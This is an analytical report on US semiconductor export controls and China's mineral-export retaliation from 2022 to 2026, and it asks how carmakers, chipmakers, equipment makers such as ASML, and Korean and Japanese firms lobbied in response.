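Carmakers lost production within weeks of China requiring export licences for rare-earth magnets in April 2025. China exported 1,238 tonnes of the magnets that May, about three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week because it ran short of magnets. Reuters reported that the trade associations for carmakers and their suppliers wrote to the Trump administration on 9 May, warning that without magnets suppliers would be unable to make parts including transmissions, power steering and seat belts.

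Defence firms suffered less visibly. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a company making drone parts for the US military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets. A trader had offered another company samarium, used in heat-resistant magnets for jet fighters, at 60 times the usual price.

Chipmakers lost the least, and no large US chip company announced a production stoppage over gallium or germanium. Smaller suppliers were more exposed. AXT, a California company that makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, forecast sales of at least $20 million for the second quarter of 2025 but reported $18 million because Chinese export permits were slow to arrive. The shortfall hurt AXT, but Nvidia lost more than a hundred times as much on unsold H20s.

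Carmakers asked the government to restore magnet supplies. They had no reason to mention chip rules, since China's April measures were a response to tariffs. Their request fits the model's prediction that firms newly drawn into a dispute would ask for something uncontroversial, such as steady supplies. But a dispute over tariffs is weak evidence of how firms would act in a dispute over chips.

Defence firms received public money to replace Chinese supplies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which runs the main US rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. That September the Defense Logistics Agency gave the United States Antimony Corporation a contract worth up to $245 million.

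The truce widened this difference by pausing the second clause of the 2024 ban and leaving the first in force. Carmakers regained access to Chinese materials, but weapons makers didn't. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, making the same point about the pause. Carmakers now have a stake in preserving the truce, while weapons makers that still can't buy from China have little to lose from another chip control and so little reason to oppose one.

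### Why the pressure falls on the government

A mineral shortage causes losses in industries unrelated to chips, much as in the model of Clayton and colleagues. Only the government both sees all the damage and can end the dispute.

Mineral export bans add little to a chip firm's potential loss, L in the earlier formula q · L, because gallium is cheap and a leading firm can usually outbid other buyers. L is large for a carmaker, but the carmaker may not know which chip rule will lead Beijing to retaliate. Both have good reason to leave the matter to the White House.

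### The chip associations' requests

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) wanted restraint before China had retaliated. On 7 October 2022, the day of the first general rule, it said it understood the goal of protecting national security and asked Washington to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and together with other countries (SIA, 2022).

The association had previously made requests about how Washington should write its rules. On 17 July 2023, two weeks after the gallium and germanium announcement, it asked the administration to hold off on further restrictions until officials had consulted industry and outside experts on the effects. It wanted any rules to be narrow, clear and coordinated with allies.

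The mineral licences gave the chipmakers' trade association a second example of Chinese retaliation, after the Micron ban, to support its case against further US controls. But US officials were then preparing the October 2023 rule, so the association's members had enough reason to make that case even without the mineral licences. Washington issued the rule anyway, three months later.

The association's later complaints focused on the rules. In January 2025, it said it was "deeply disappointed" by the AI Diffusion Rule (SIA, 2025). In April, weeks after the rare-earth licences began, it told BIS that the rule was "poorly calibrated" and would affect ordinary computing projects, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

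By the autumn of 2026 it was seeking public money and allied production to reduce supply risk. At a Washington seminar on chip materials, its chief executive, Michael Robbins, asked for an extension of a tax credit for chip investment that expires at the end of the year. He also encouraged joint supply networks with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia, United Daily News of Taiwan reported. Neither request requires Washington to loosen any control on China, so both are safer to make in public than a call for restraint.

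### Magnets and the return of the H20

In July 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, three months after stopping the sales. Two members of Trump's cabinet said minerals were part of the reason. Howard Lutnick told CNBC that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the H20 "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in its talks with China in Geneva and London that spring.

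Bessent had told Congress in June that there was no "quid pro quo" of chips for rare earths. He and Lutnick also had a reason to describe the decision as a trade afterwards, since China hawks were criticising it as a gift to Nvidia and Beijing. China's commerce ministry said the United States had acted on its own initiative and didn't describe the decision as an exchange.

The order of events fits more than one account. Chinese magnet shipments to the United States rose from 46 tonnes in May to 353 tonnes in June, before the H20 decision, so China may have delivered its side of a bargain first. But Washington had already given something in return by early July, when it lifted the restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May as the magnet dispute worsened. The trade of software for magnets is easier to establish, because Washington imposed the restrictions largely to gain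 leverage in that dispute and lifted them after the London agreement.

Huang had also met Trump at the White House days before the H20 decision, and some of the president's advisers accepted Nvidia's argument that the controls helped Huawei. Minerals probably gave the administration another reason to grant what Nvidia was already asking for. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered, and Nvidia did not need to bring up magnets itself.

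### The rule on majority-owned affiliates

The connection is much clearer for the Affiliates Rule, which BIS announced on 29 September 2025. Beijing published the rare-earth rules ten days later, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October. MOFCOM presented the two resulting concessions together, saying that Washington would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and China would suspend its October measures for the same period.

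*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, likewise describes the two suspensions as an exchange. BIS gave no substantive reason when it extended its own suspension in November 2026, and it left the public comments on the rule for future rulemaking. The companies that had objected to the rule therefore got relief because of the negotiations with China rather than because of their arguments.

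The suspension spared many US exporters from having to trace the owners of their Chinese customers. It came within six weeks of the rule's announcement, and exporters did not have to argue in public that a security rule cost them too much. A company that expects Beijing to bargain a rule away gains less by lobbying against it and can save its credibility for opposing another rule. But companies can't count on such help. The rule would return automatically when the suspension ends, and Crowell & Moring advises exporters to update their screening procedures now.

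### What the truce covers

Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in Busan on 30 October 2025. Washington also halved its 20% tariff over fentanyl, and both sides suspended port fees on each other's ships for a year. China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of US soybeans annually from 2026 to 2028, according to Hogan Lovells' *Trump-Xi meeting calmed U.S.-China trade tensions with initial agreements* (2025). In September 2026 the two governments extended the arrangement to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).

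| Suspended measure | Imposed by | First end date | New end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth rules of October 2025 | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Export ban on 16 US organisations | China | 10 November 2026 | About 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

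Exporters still need a Chinese licence to send gallium to the United States during the suspension, which only means that MOFCOM reviews applications normally instead of presuming a refusal. Suppliers to the 16 organisations must also apply to the ministry case by case (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

The two governments never agreed on how much China had conceded. The White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals, amounting to "de facto removal" of the controls it had imposed since 2023. Hogan Lovells observed that China, in its own statements, promised only to suspend the October rules and relax its reviews. US officials have since complained repeatedly that magnets were arriving too slowly. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, raised the delays again with Vice Premier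 He Lifeng in a video call in early November 2026.

The two governments also disagreed about chips. Chinese officials appear to have understood that Washington would pause new technology controls, but US statements did not confirm this, so Washington could easily break the bargain without admitting it. Bloomberg, in a report carried by El Espectador, called the arrangement a tacit understanding that helped hold the truce together, with China keeping minerals flowing in return.

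### The rule of November 2026

Washington tested that understanding within weeks of extending the truce's suspensions, when BIS filed the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. The rule limits what data centres may rent to Chinese companies and requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which US officials regard as smuggling routes. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they report the shipments. Commerce may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

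The rule threatened a large part of China's computing supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The actual loss will depend on enforcement and the exceptions. Chinese companies may still rent chips in the United States, and they may rent them anywhere for software that recommends products or videos.

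On 17 November, MOFCOM accused Washington of departing from what the two leaders had agreed and promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry did not specify a measure or deadline. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics pointed out that Washington presents the rule as closing gaps in existing controls. If Beijing accepted that description, it could treat the truce as intact.

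Trump landed in Shenzhen the next day for a summit alongside the APEC meeting of Pacific economies. Xi met him at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. Xi said the two sides should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation. US media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits.

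Beijing could then have retaliated simply by letting its pause on the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, MOFCOM extended the pause for two months. At about the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

### Why Beijing held back

Nvidia had reinstated Huang the day before the extension. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official at Georgetown University, thought China had probably already planned to extend the pause but might have announced the extension early to send Trump a message (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said that Beijing was keeping the dispute over AI away from the truce, not rewarding Huang's return, and that it was retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip control went further.

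The dates support Zhao's reading. The new pause ends 17 days after the rest of the truce, so Beijing can see whether Trump renews the truce before deciding whether to extend the pause. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a US licence, so the first clear evidence of how strictly Washington enforces the rule may come after both Chinese pauses expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, said China had "many options" and its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies.

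Restraint also did little harm to part of Chinese industry. On 17 November shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, while shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, rose by as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for Chinese products. The Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese chips, so it may partly welcome the rule.

Reviving the ban would also have hurt China in the long run. On the day of MOFCOM's threat, Trump was in Manila with the leaders of India, Australia and Japan, promoting deals to reduce their reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. Each time China cuts off supplies, projects that reduce this reliance become easier to finance.

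The episode helps firms estimate q, the chance that Beijing retaliates against a new control. Washington tightened its controls in seven major steps between October 2022 and November 2026: the general rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024, the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 licence requirement, the Affiliates Rule and the remote-access rule. Beijing answered three of the seven, about 43%, with new mineral controls within a fortnight. Seven cases is a very small sample, and Beijing may yet respond to the last one. But trade associations that warn that retaliation is certain now have to explain a recent counter-example, which supporters of tighter controls will cite.

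The calm may not last until January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20% on China. China's commerce ministry called for talks and reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Congress could upset the arrangement without Trump. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat once the new Congress meets in January, with China again restricting rare earths. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. If Congress passes it with the defence package, equipment makers will lose Chinese sales directly, and Chinese retaliation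 could cut off magnets to carmakers, which don't buy such equipment.

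## Equipment makers and chip firms in allied countries

Beijing still wants most of the machines that the Match Act would stop foreign firms from selling to China, because Chinese factories can't yet make advanced chips in volume without foreign equipment. For most machines, b, the chance that Beijing allows a sale, is therefore close to 1, and an equipment maker that gets permission from Washington can expect to use it. Nvidia is in nearly the opposite position, because its licensed chips are in Hong Kong while Chinese officials decide whether to admit them. An American equipment maker worries less about Beijing blocking a sale than about a Japanese or Dutch competitor taking one that Washington forbids.

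### How much the five largest makers sell in China

The most recent American figures come from Lam Research (2026) and Reuters' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026). ASML's shares of revenue from China come from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* and, for 2025, from Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). China supplied 39% of KLA's revenue of about $3.2 billion in the quarter to September 2025, according to Finviz's *KLA Corporation Q1 Earnings Surpass Estimates, Revenues Increase Y/Y*. KLA's latest share is estimated at about a quarter, based on a similar total and the $830 million in Chinese revenue that the data site OpenCapital gives for January to March 2026.

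| Firm | China's share of revenue | Period | Earlier share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials | 25% | Quarter to October 2026 | 29% a year earlier |
| Lam Research | 35% | Quarter to September 2026 | 43% a year earlier |
| KLA | About a quarter (estimate) | Quarter to March 2026 | 39% in the quarter to September 2025 |
| ASML | 19% | First nine months of 2026 | 29% in 2025 |
| Tokyo Electron | Higher than ASML's | 2026 | Nearly half in the quarter to June 2024 |

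China's share of a company's revenue can fall even while its sales there rise. Applied Materials' sales in China rose about 35% from a year earlier to $2.64 billion in the quarter, but its sales elsewhere grew faster because of the AI boom. Lam's total revenue rose 54% over the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits*, so its Chinese sales must have grown from about $2.3 billion to $2.9 billion. Lam expects China's share to drop again in the December quarter as Chinese-owned customers buy less. It also says US licence rules have reduced its Chinese revenue and may reduce it further, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

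### Beijing's rule for local machines

Chu's list of measures includes the 50% minimum for Chinese equipment that Beijing introduced in December 2025. Reuters reported that officials had not published the rule. Companies seeking approval for a new factory had to show from their purchase tenders that they met the minimum. Officials relaxed it for advanced production lines because Chinese suppliers could not yet provide everything those lines need.

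Chinese suppliers' share of China's spending on chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Hindustan Times cites. In a hypothetical new factory with a $10 billion equipment budget, $2.5 billion would go to Chinese suppliers and $2.5 billion to ASML for lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns and which no Chinese firm can yet supply in volume. Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, Tokyo Electron and other foreign toolmakers would share the remaining $5 billion. If the factory had to buy half its equipment from Chinese suppliers but kept the same lithography machines, ASML would lose nothing, while the other foreign toolmakers' sales would fall by half to $2.5 billion.

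The rule weakens the makers' main argument against US controls, that controls push China to build its own machines. When Beijing introduced the requirement, Washington had not substantively updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, and had just suspended the Affiliates Rule. The makers can answer that Chinese planners were reacting to the controls of 2022 to 2024 and expected more. Bernstein's figures can't show which explanation is right, because planners would have bought more Chinese machines whether they feared new controls or simply wanted a national industry.

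### What the American makers ask for

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had told US officials in a series of meetings that the controls were backfiring, hurting American firms while doing less than Washington had hoped to slow China. Their complaint stemmed from a difference in servicing rules. American firms may not service machines in China's most advanced factories, but ChinaTalk notes that the Dutch and Japanese governments still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for types of machine that no company may now sell there.

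A hypothetical example shows why it matters to an American equipment maker whether allies match US controls. The American firm sells $3 billion of etching machines a year in China, and a Japanese rival sells $2 billion. If only Washington bans the sales, the American firm loses $3 billion and the rival may take all of it. If Tokyo imposes the same ban, the American firm still loses $3 billion, but the rival sells nothing in China, which is up to $5 billion a year less than under an American-only ban. If the rival spends 15% of its revenue on research, it would then have up to $750 million less each year for designing machines that compete with the American firm's in Taiwan and South Korea.

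The American maker would therefore like no control best and an American-only control least. Asking for no control is awkward in Washington, for the reasons Bauerle Danzman gives, but asking that allies share the burden sounds fair and patriotic. The same request can also delay a rule, since a firm that expects the allies to refuse can insist that they adopt matching controls and end up with no control.

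US equipment makers also have credibility to protect. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle Commerce Department allegations that it had shipped equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without licences.

In October 2025 Applied Materials estimated that the Affiliates Rule would cost it about $600 million of revenue in its 2026 financial year. It therefore had a large stake in the deal with Beijing that suspended the rule a month later.

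### The Match Act

Members of both parties introduced the Match Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in the House and Senate in April 2026. The bill would write into law what American equipment makers say they want. The US would first negotiate with allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, for controls equivalent to its own. If they did not agree in time, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to their firms' machines through the foreign direct product rule. The department's December 2024 equipment rules had exempted Dutch and Japanese firms from that rule.

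Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two restrictions, one of which would ban sales of immersion lithography machines anywhere in China. These machines shine deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water onto the silicon. By exposing the same layer several times, a factory can print finer circuits than a single pass allows. ASML makes most of these machines, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest.

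The other restriction names five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Sellers would need a licence to supply or service any factory these companies own, and Commerce would normally refuse it. Current rules focus on individual plants. The sponsors argue that this lets a company buy machines for an old factory and then move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

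This second part would hurt American makers too, because some of the five still buy American machines for their large older-chip factories. An earlier draft also banned sales of cryogenic etching tools, which carve very deep holes in memory chips at low temperatures. The amendment that dropped the ban benefits Lam and Tokyo Electron, which compete to sell these tools, though that alone doesn't prove either firm asked for the change.

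The Senate text gave officials 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a 240-day limit in April by 36 votes to 8. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary by amuse on X that opposes the bill, the committee's text also barred officials from using a waiver to accept allied rules that achieved less than the American ones.

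The compromise text for the defence package makes one concession to equipment makers. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that firms would need US permission to service restricted machines already in China, whereas earlier versions would have banned such work outright. Zhang describes a Senate text under which the Commerce Department would have required licences for this work and refused them as a matter of policy. If the department adopts the same policy, the concession will make little practical difference.

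The strongest argument for the bill is that Chinese factories already own the machines it covers. By one estimate in Hindustan Times, they have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI processors. Only about 40% of these chips work, compared with the usual 80%, but Huawei can still sell the ones that do. Without maintenance, the machines would produce fewer good chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). New sales matter less in the short run, because CXMT and YMTC have bought enough machines for three years of expansion.

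Opponents answer that existing controls already hold back the most advanced production, and that a wider ban would hit ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more. Hindustan Times also cites a pseudonymous lithography specialist who warns that if ASML's engineers left, a Chinese competitor could hire the company's local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

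A statute would also change what Beijing could gain by retaliating. Washington could trade away the Affiliates Rule because BIS had written it and could suspend it, but ChinaTalk points out that no administration could drop the Match Act's controls on its own authority. The X account amuse objects to the bill because, it argues, Congress would be taking leverage from Trump just as the Dutch came to negotiate. Beijing might conclude that withholding minerals over equipment controls no longer works. Or it might turn its pressure on firms with influence in Congress, such as carmakers with large plants in members' districts.

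### ASML and the Dutch government

ASML is more exposed to this bill than any American maker because the bill covers the type of machine it sells to China. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. The lost revenue would equal nearly three-quarters of the roughly 20% of sales that ASML expects from China this year, so the estimate probably includes sales of new machines as well as maintenance. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

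ASML's public arguments are mostly about whether the controls work. Dassen said in October 2026 that the proposed restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. Two years earlier, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that it was getting harder to defend the controls on national security grounds.

The Dutch government mainly cites sovereignty. It objects to Washington deciding for it and would rather judge each sale case by case. It has cooperated before, keeping ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 and restricting the company's best deep-ultraviolet machines in 2023. In September 2024, after tightening its own rules, it took over licensing of two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, from Washington.

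On a visit to Beijing on 25 November 2026, Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters that the Dutch wanted to make sure the US MATCH bill did not pass, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect," he said. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the United States was "not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters.

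The European Commission and several large EU states have backed the Dutch against the US MATCH Act, and the EU has begun to consider its own measures against the United States, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten intends to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 4 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that he would also appeal directly to Congress.

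Fear of China may have strengthened this resistance, but the Dutch would object to a foreign legislature controlling their largest technology company even if Beijing never responded, and ASML would lose the sales either way. Beijing has so far had little reason to punish ASML itself, since Chinese factories need its engineers. But the Dutch have recently seen how Beijing can hurt their neighbours' industries.

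### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that switch or regulate current and cost a few cents each. A car contains hundreds of such chips. Nexperia is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, which Washington put on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block the company's decisions. He cited serious management failings and a risk that its know-how would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, in early October.

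MOFCOM answered on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting its products. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of the output to China to be cut up and packaged, so European carmakers soon began to run short of parts. Their association warned at the end of the month that assembly lines might stop within days. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada.

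The carmakers asked for a quick diplomatic settlement and took no position on who should own Nexperia. They got most of what they wanted through talks between Washington and Beijing. On 1 November, after the Busan summit, the White House said China would let Nexperia's Chinese plant resume shipments. MOFCOM began exempting chips for civilian use, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The company's European and Chinese units kept fighting over payments and wafers, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been managed.

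China imposed its export ban in direct response to the Dutch intervention, so ownership was the immediate cause, but chip controls helped to start the quarrel. According to court papers, US officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to win an exemption from the Entity List restrictions. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. Even if he is right, the Dutch suffered from a dispute that US rules had made harder to avoid, and carmakers with no stake in Nexperia's ownership or the chip controls had to wait for Washington to settle it.

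### Japan: a warning about tools and a quarrel about Taiwan

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The reported threat was general, but Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that Beijing might respond by cutting off minerals that carmakers need.

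This is the clearest known example of the q · L effect in a dispute over chip controls. Toyota sells no chipmaking machines, but a control on them gave it something to lose, so it raised its concern privately with the Japanese government. It also had a smaller stake in chips through an investment in TSMC's Japanese factory. Bauerle Danzman's argument would predict a private approach when politicians treat a rule as a security question. The account relies on unnamed sources.

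China's warning may have influenced Tokyo, but Japan had other reasons to favor lenient rules. Washington's December 2024 equipment rules exempted Japan, which protected Tokyo Electron's sales and spared the government a public clash. The warning did not stop Japan from proposing in January 2025 to add more chip-related goods to its export control list. Tokyo Electron has left most of the public argument to its government and has said little except that it will follow the rules. It sells a larger share of its output to China than ASML does, so it probably has at least as much reason to want lenient rules.

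Beijing did eventually cut Japan off from some minerals, but over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be grounds for Japan to use force. In January 2026 China restricted exports of heavy rare earths and magnets to Japanese companies and opened an anti-dumping case against dichlorosilane, a gas that Japanese firms sell to chipmakers. On 24 February it banned exports of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese organisations that it said supplied Japan's armed forces. Japan had not announced any new chip controls that might have provoked these steps.

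If Beijing will withhold magnets over a remark about Taiwan, a firm like Toyota has less reason to lobby against controls on chipmaking machines, because avoiding them offers less protection than it seemed to in 2024. A second supplier would protect the firm better. Japan learned this in 2010, when China held up rare-earth shipments during a dispute over islands that both countries claim, and by the 2020s it had cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60%.

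### Samsung and SK Hynix

In April 2023, while China was reviewing the products of the American memory maker Micron, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked South Korea to urge its two memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, not to make up the shortfall if Beijing banned Micron. The aim was to make a ban hurt China by leaving its buyers short of memory.

Seoul avoided a direct answer. After Beijing banned Micron from critical infrastructure in May 2023, a vice trade minister, Jang Young-jin, said the companies would judge for themselves what to do. Samsung and SK Hynix said little in public. Reuters reported in October 2025 that both had gained from the growth of Chinese data centres that Micron missed, as had the Chinese chipmakers YMTC and CXMT. Any restraint the Korean firms showed was therefore brief or slight.

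Washington had strong leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix. Samsung makes about 40% of its flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi, and both plants need American machines and spare parts. BIS exempted them from the October 2022 rules for a year, then gave them open-ended permission in October 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year, then approved shipments to the plants for 2026 only. Having to seek approval every year gives both companies good reason to avoid disputes with BIS.

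Samsung and SK Hynix mostly relied on the South Korean government to lobby Washington for them. In May 2023, two days after the Micron ban, Seoul asked the Commerce Department to let firms that take CHIPS Act subsidies expand their advanced Chinese factories by 10% over ten years, double the proposed limit. The department kept the limit at 5%. The request was meant to protect plants the companies already owned, and they would have wanted it even if Beijing had not acted against Micron.

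China has not punished Samsung or SK Hynix over US chip controls, but it has retaliated against South Korea before. When Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, Chinese authorities closed most of the retailer Lotte's supermarkets in China and stopped group tours to South Korea. They did not target memory chips, because Chinese phone and computer makers could not do without them. That protection is shrinking as the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC grow. The Match Act would slow their growth by limiting the machines they can buy, which gives Samsung and SK Hynix a commercial reason to hope that it passes.

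## How far retaliation explains what firms ask for

Beijing has never punished ASML, Samsung or SK Hynix over chip controls, yet all three have wanted looser rules on their Chinese business, much as Nvidia has. If retaliation drove the lobbying, the firms Beijing punished should ask for something different from the firms it didn't. The table compares what each firm wanted before and after the Chinese measure it faced.

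| Firm | Chinese measure | Request before | Request after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Antitrust case, summons and purchase limits, 2024–26 | Clear limits and freedom to sell chips that met them | The same, plus a stronger chip for China |
| AMD | Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, 2025 | Permission to sell a chip made for China | The same, with a payment to Washington |
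| Micron | Security review and partial ban, 2023 | Action against Chinese rivals, and subsidies | Subsidies |
| Intel | Industry body's call for a review, 2024 | No further restrictions on sales to China | No documented change |
| Qualcomm | Probe of its Autotalks purchase, 2025 | Permission to supply Huawei, and no further restrictions | No documented change |
| Texas Instruments, Analog Devices | Anti-dumping case, 2025 | None documented on AI chips | None documented on AI chips |
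| Applied Materials, Lam, KLA | 50% rule for Chinese equipment, 2025 | Softer controls, or the same controls on allied rivals | No documented change |
| ASML | None aimed at it | Fewer limits on its machines | Not applicable |
| Samsung, SK Hynix | None over chip controls | Exemptions for their plants in China | Not applicable |
| Toyota | Reported threat to minerals, 2024 | None known | Private warning to Tokyo about equipment controls |
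| US carmakers | Licences for magnets, 2025 | None known on magnets | Restored magnet supplies |

A firm with no documented change in its requests may have made new ones in private. Still, the companies that make chips and chipmaking machines mostly asked for the same things before and after Beijing retaliated, and the new requests came from carmakers.

### The three predictions

The model predicted that Chinese purchase limits would weaken a firm's interest in US licences unless it expected the market to reopen. Nvidia kept asking for licences throughout. It left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecasts, but each forecast covers a single quarter, so the omission shows only that Nvidia expected no such sales soon.

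Nvidia did eventually make money from the permission, selling $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. If it kept about half the price as gross profit, as it would on an H200 after the tariff, it made about $1.2 billion. Its disclosed lobbying in 2025 cost nearly $5 million, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The model assumes that a firm saves its credibility in Washington for requests likely to be profitable. Nvidia used its credibility freely while Beijing was refusing its chips, so either it expected the market to reopen or it valued its credibility less than the model assumes.

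The model also predicts that threats will draw in firms that chip controls don't touch. If the unnamed sources are right, Toyota fits this prediction, because it privately linked a threat over minerals to a chip control. No other firm outside the chip industry is known to have done this, though others may have done so privately. American carmakers asked for magnets and European ones for Nexperia's chips, but neither group campaigned against the US rules on chips. Bauerle Danzman's argument fits these requests better than the model does.

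The last prediction was that a firm with nothing left to lose in China would support controls that helped it. Micron comes closest to being such a firm, but it still sells memory to Chinese carmakers and phone makers, and it wanted action against its Chinese rivals before Beijing banned Micron.

Nvidia is a less obvious example of a firm whose position was shaped by retaliation. On 30 November 2026 it said it would support legislation to authorise the new remote-access restrictions, TechRadar reported. Colette Kress had already told investors that the remote-access rule would not reduce revenue, so Nvidia had little to lose by supporting it. But Beijing's purchase limits were already four months old when Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act in December 2025. The smuggling scandal and Huang's resignation came between the two dates, and they explain the change of tone better than anything Beijing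 did.

### Firms opposed controls before Beijing retaliated

Chip firms also have a simpler reason to oppose controls: they lose sales. In November 2020 SEMI urged BIS to "proceed cautiously" in deciding which basic technologies to control. By October 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association was already arguing for shared, targeted rules. In April 2025 the association still wanted controls aligned with "other key supplier nations", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025). That October the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) put avoiding unilateral controls first among its recommendations on the Affiliates Rule. Beijing's measures in between had barely changed what the association asked for.

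The best measurement of what controls cost US firms comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). It used the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to its restricted lists and a database of business relationships to identify their US suppliers. The share-price sample has 250 such events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. For each event, the study compared the supplier's share price, from ten days before the listing to twenty days after, with the price predicted by a standard model of market returns.

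Suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than the model predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all suppliers lost a combined $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell relative to exporters of similar size in the same industry.

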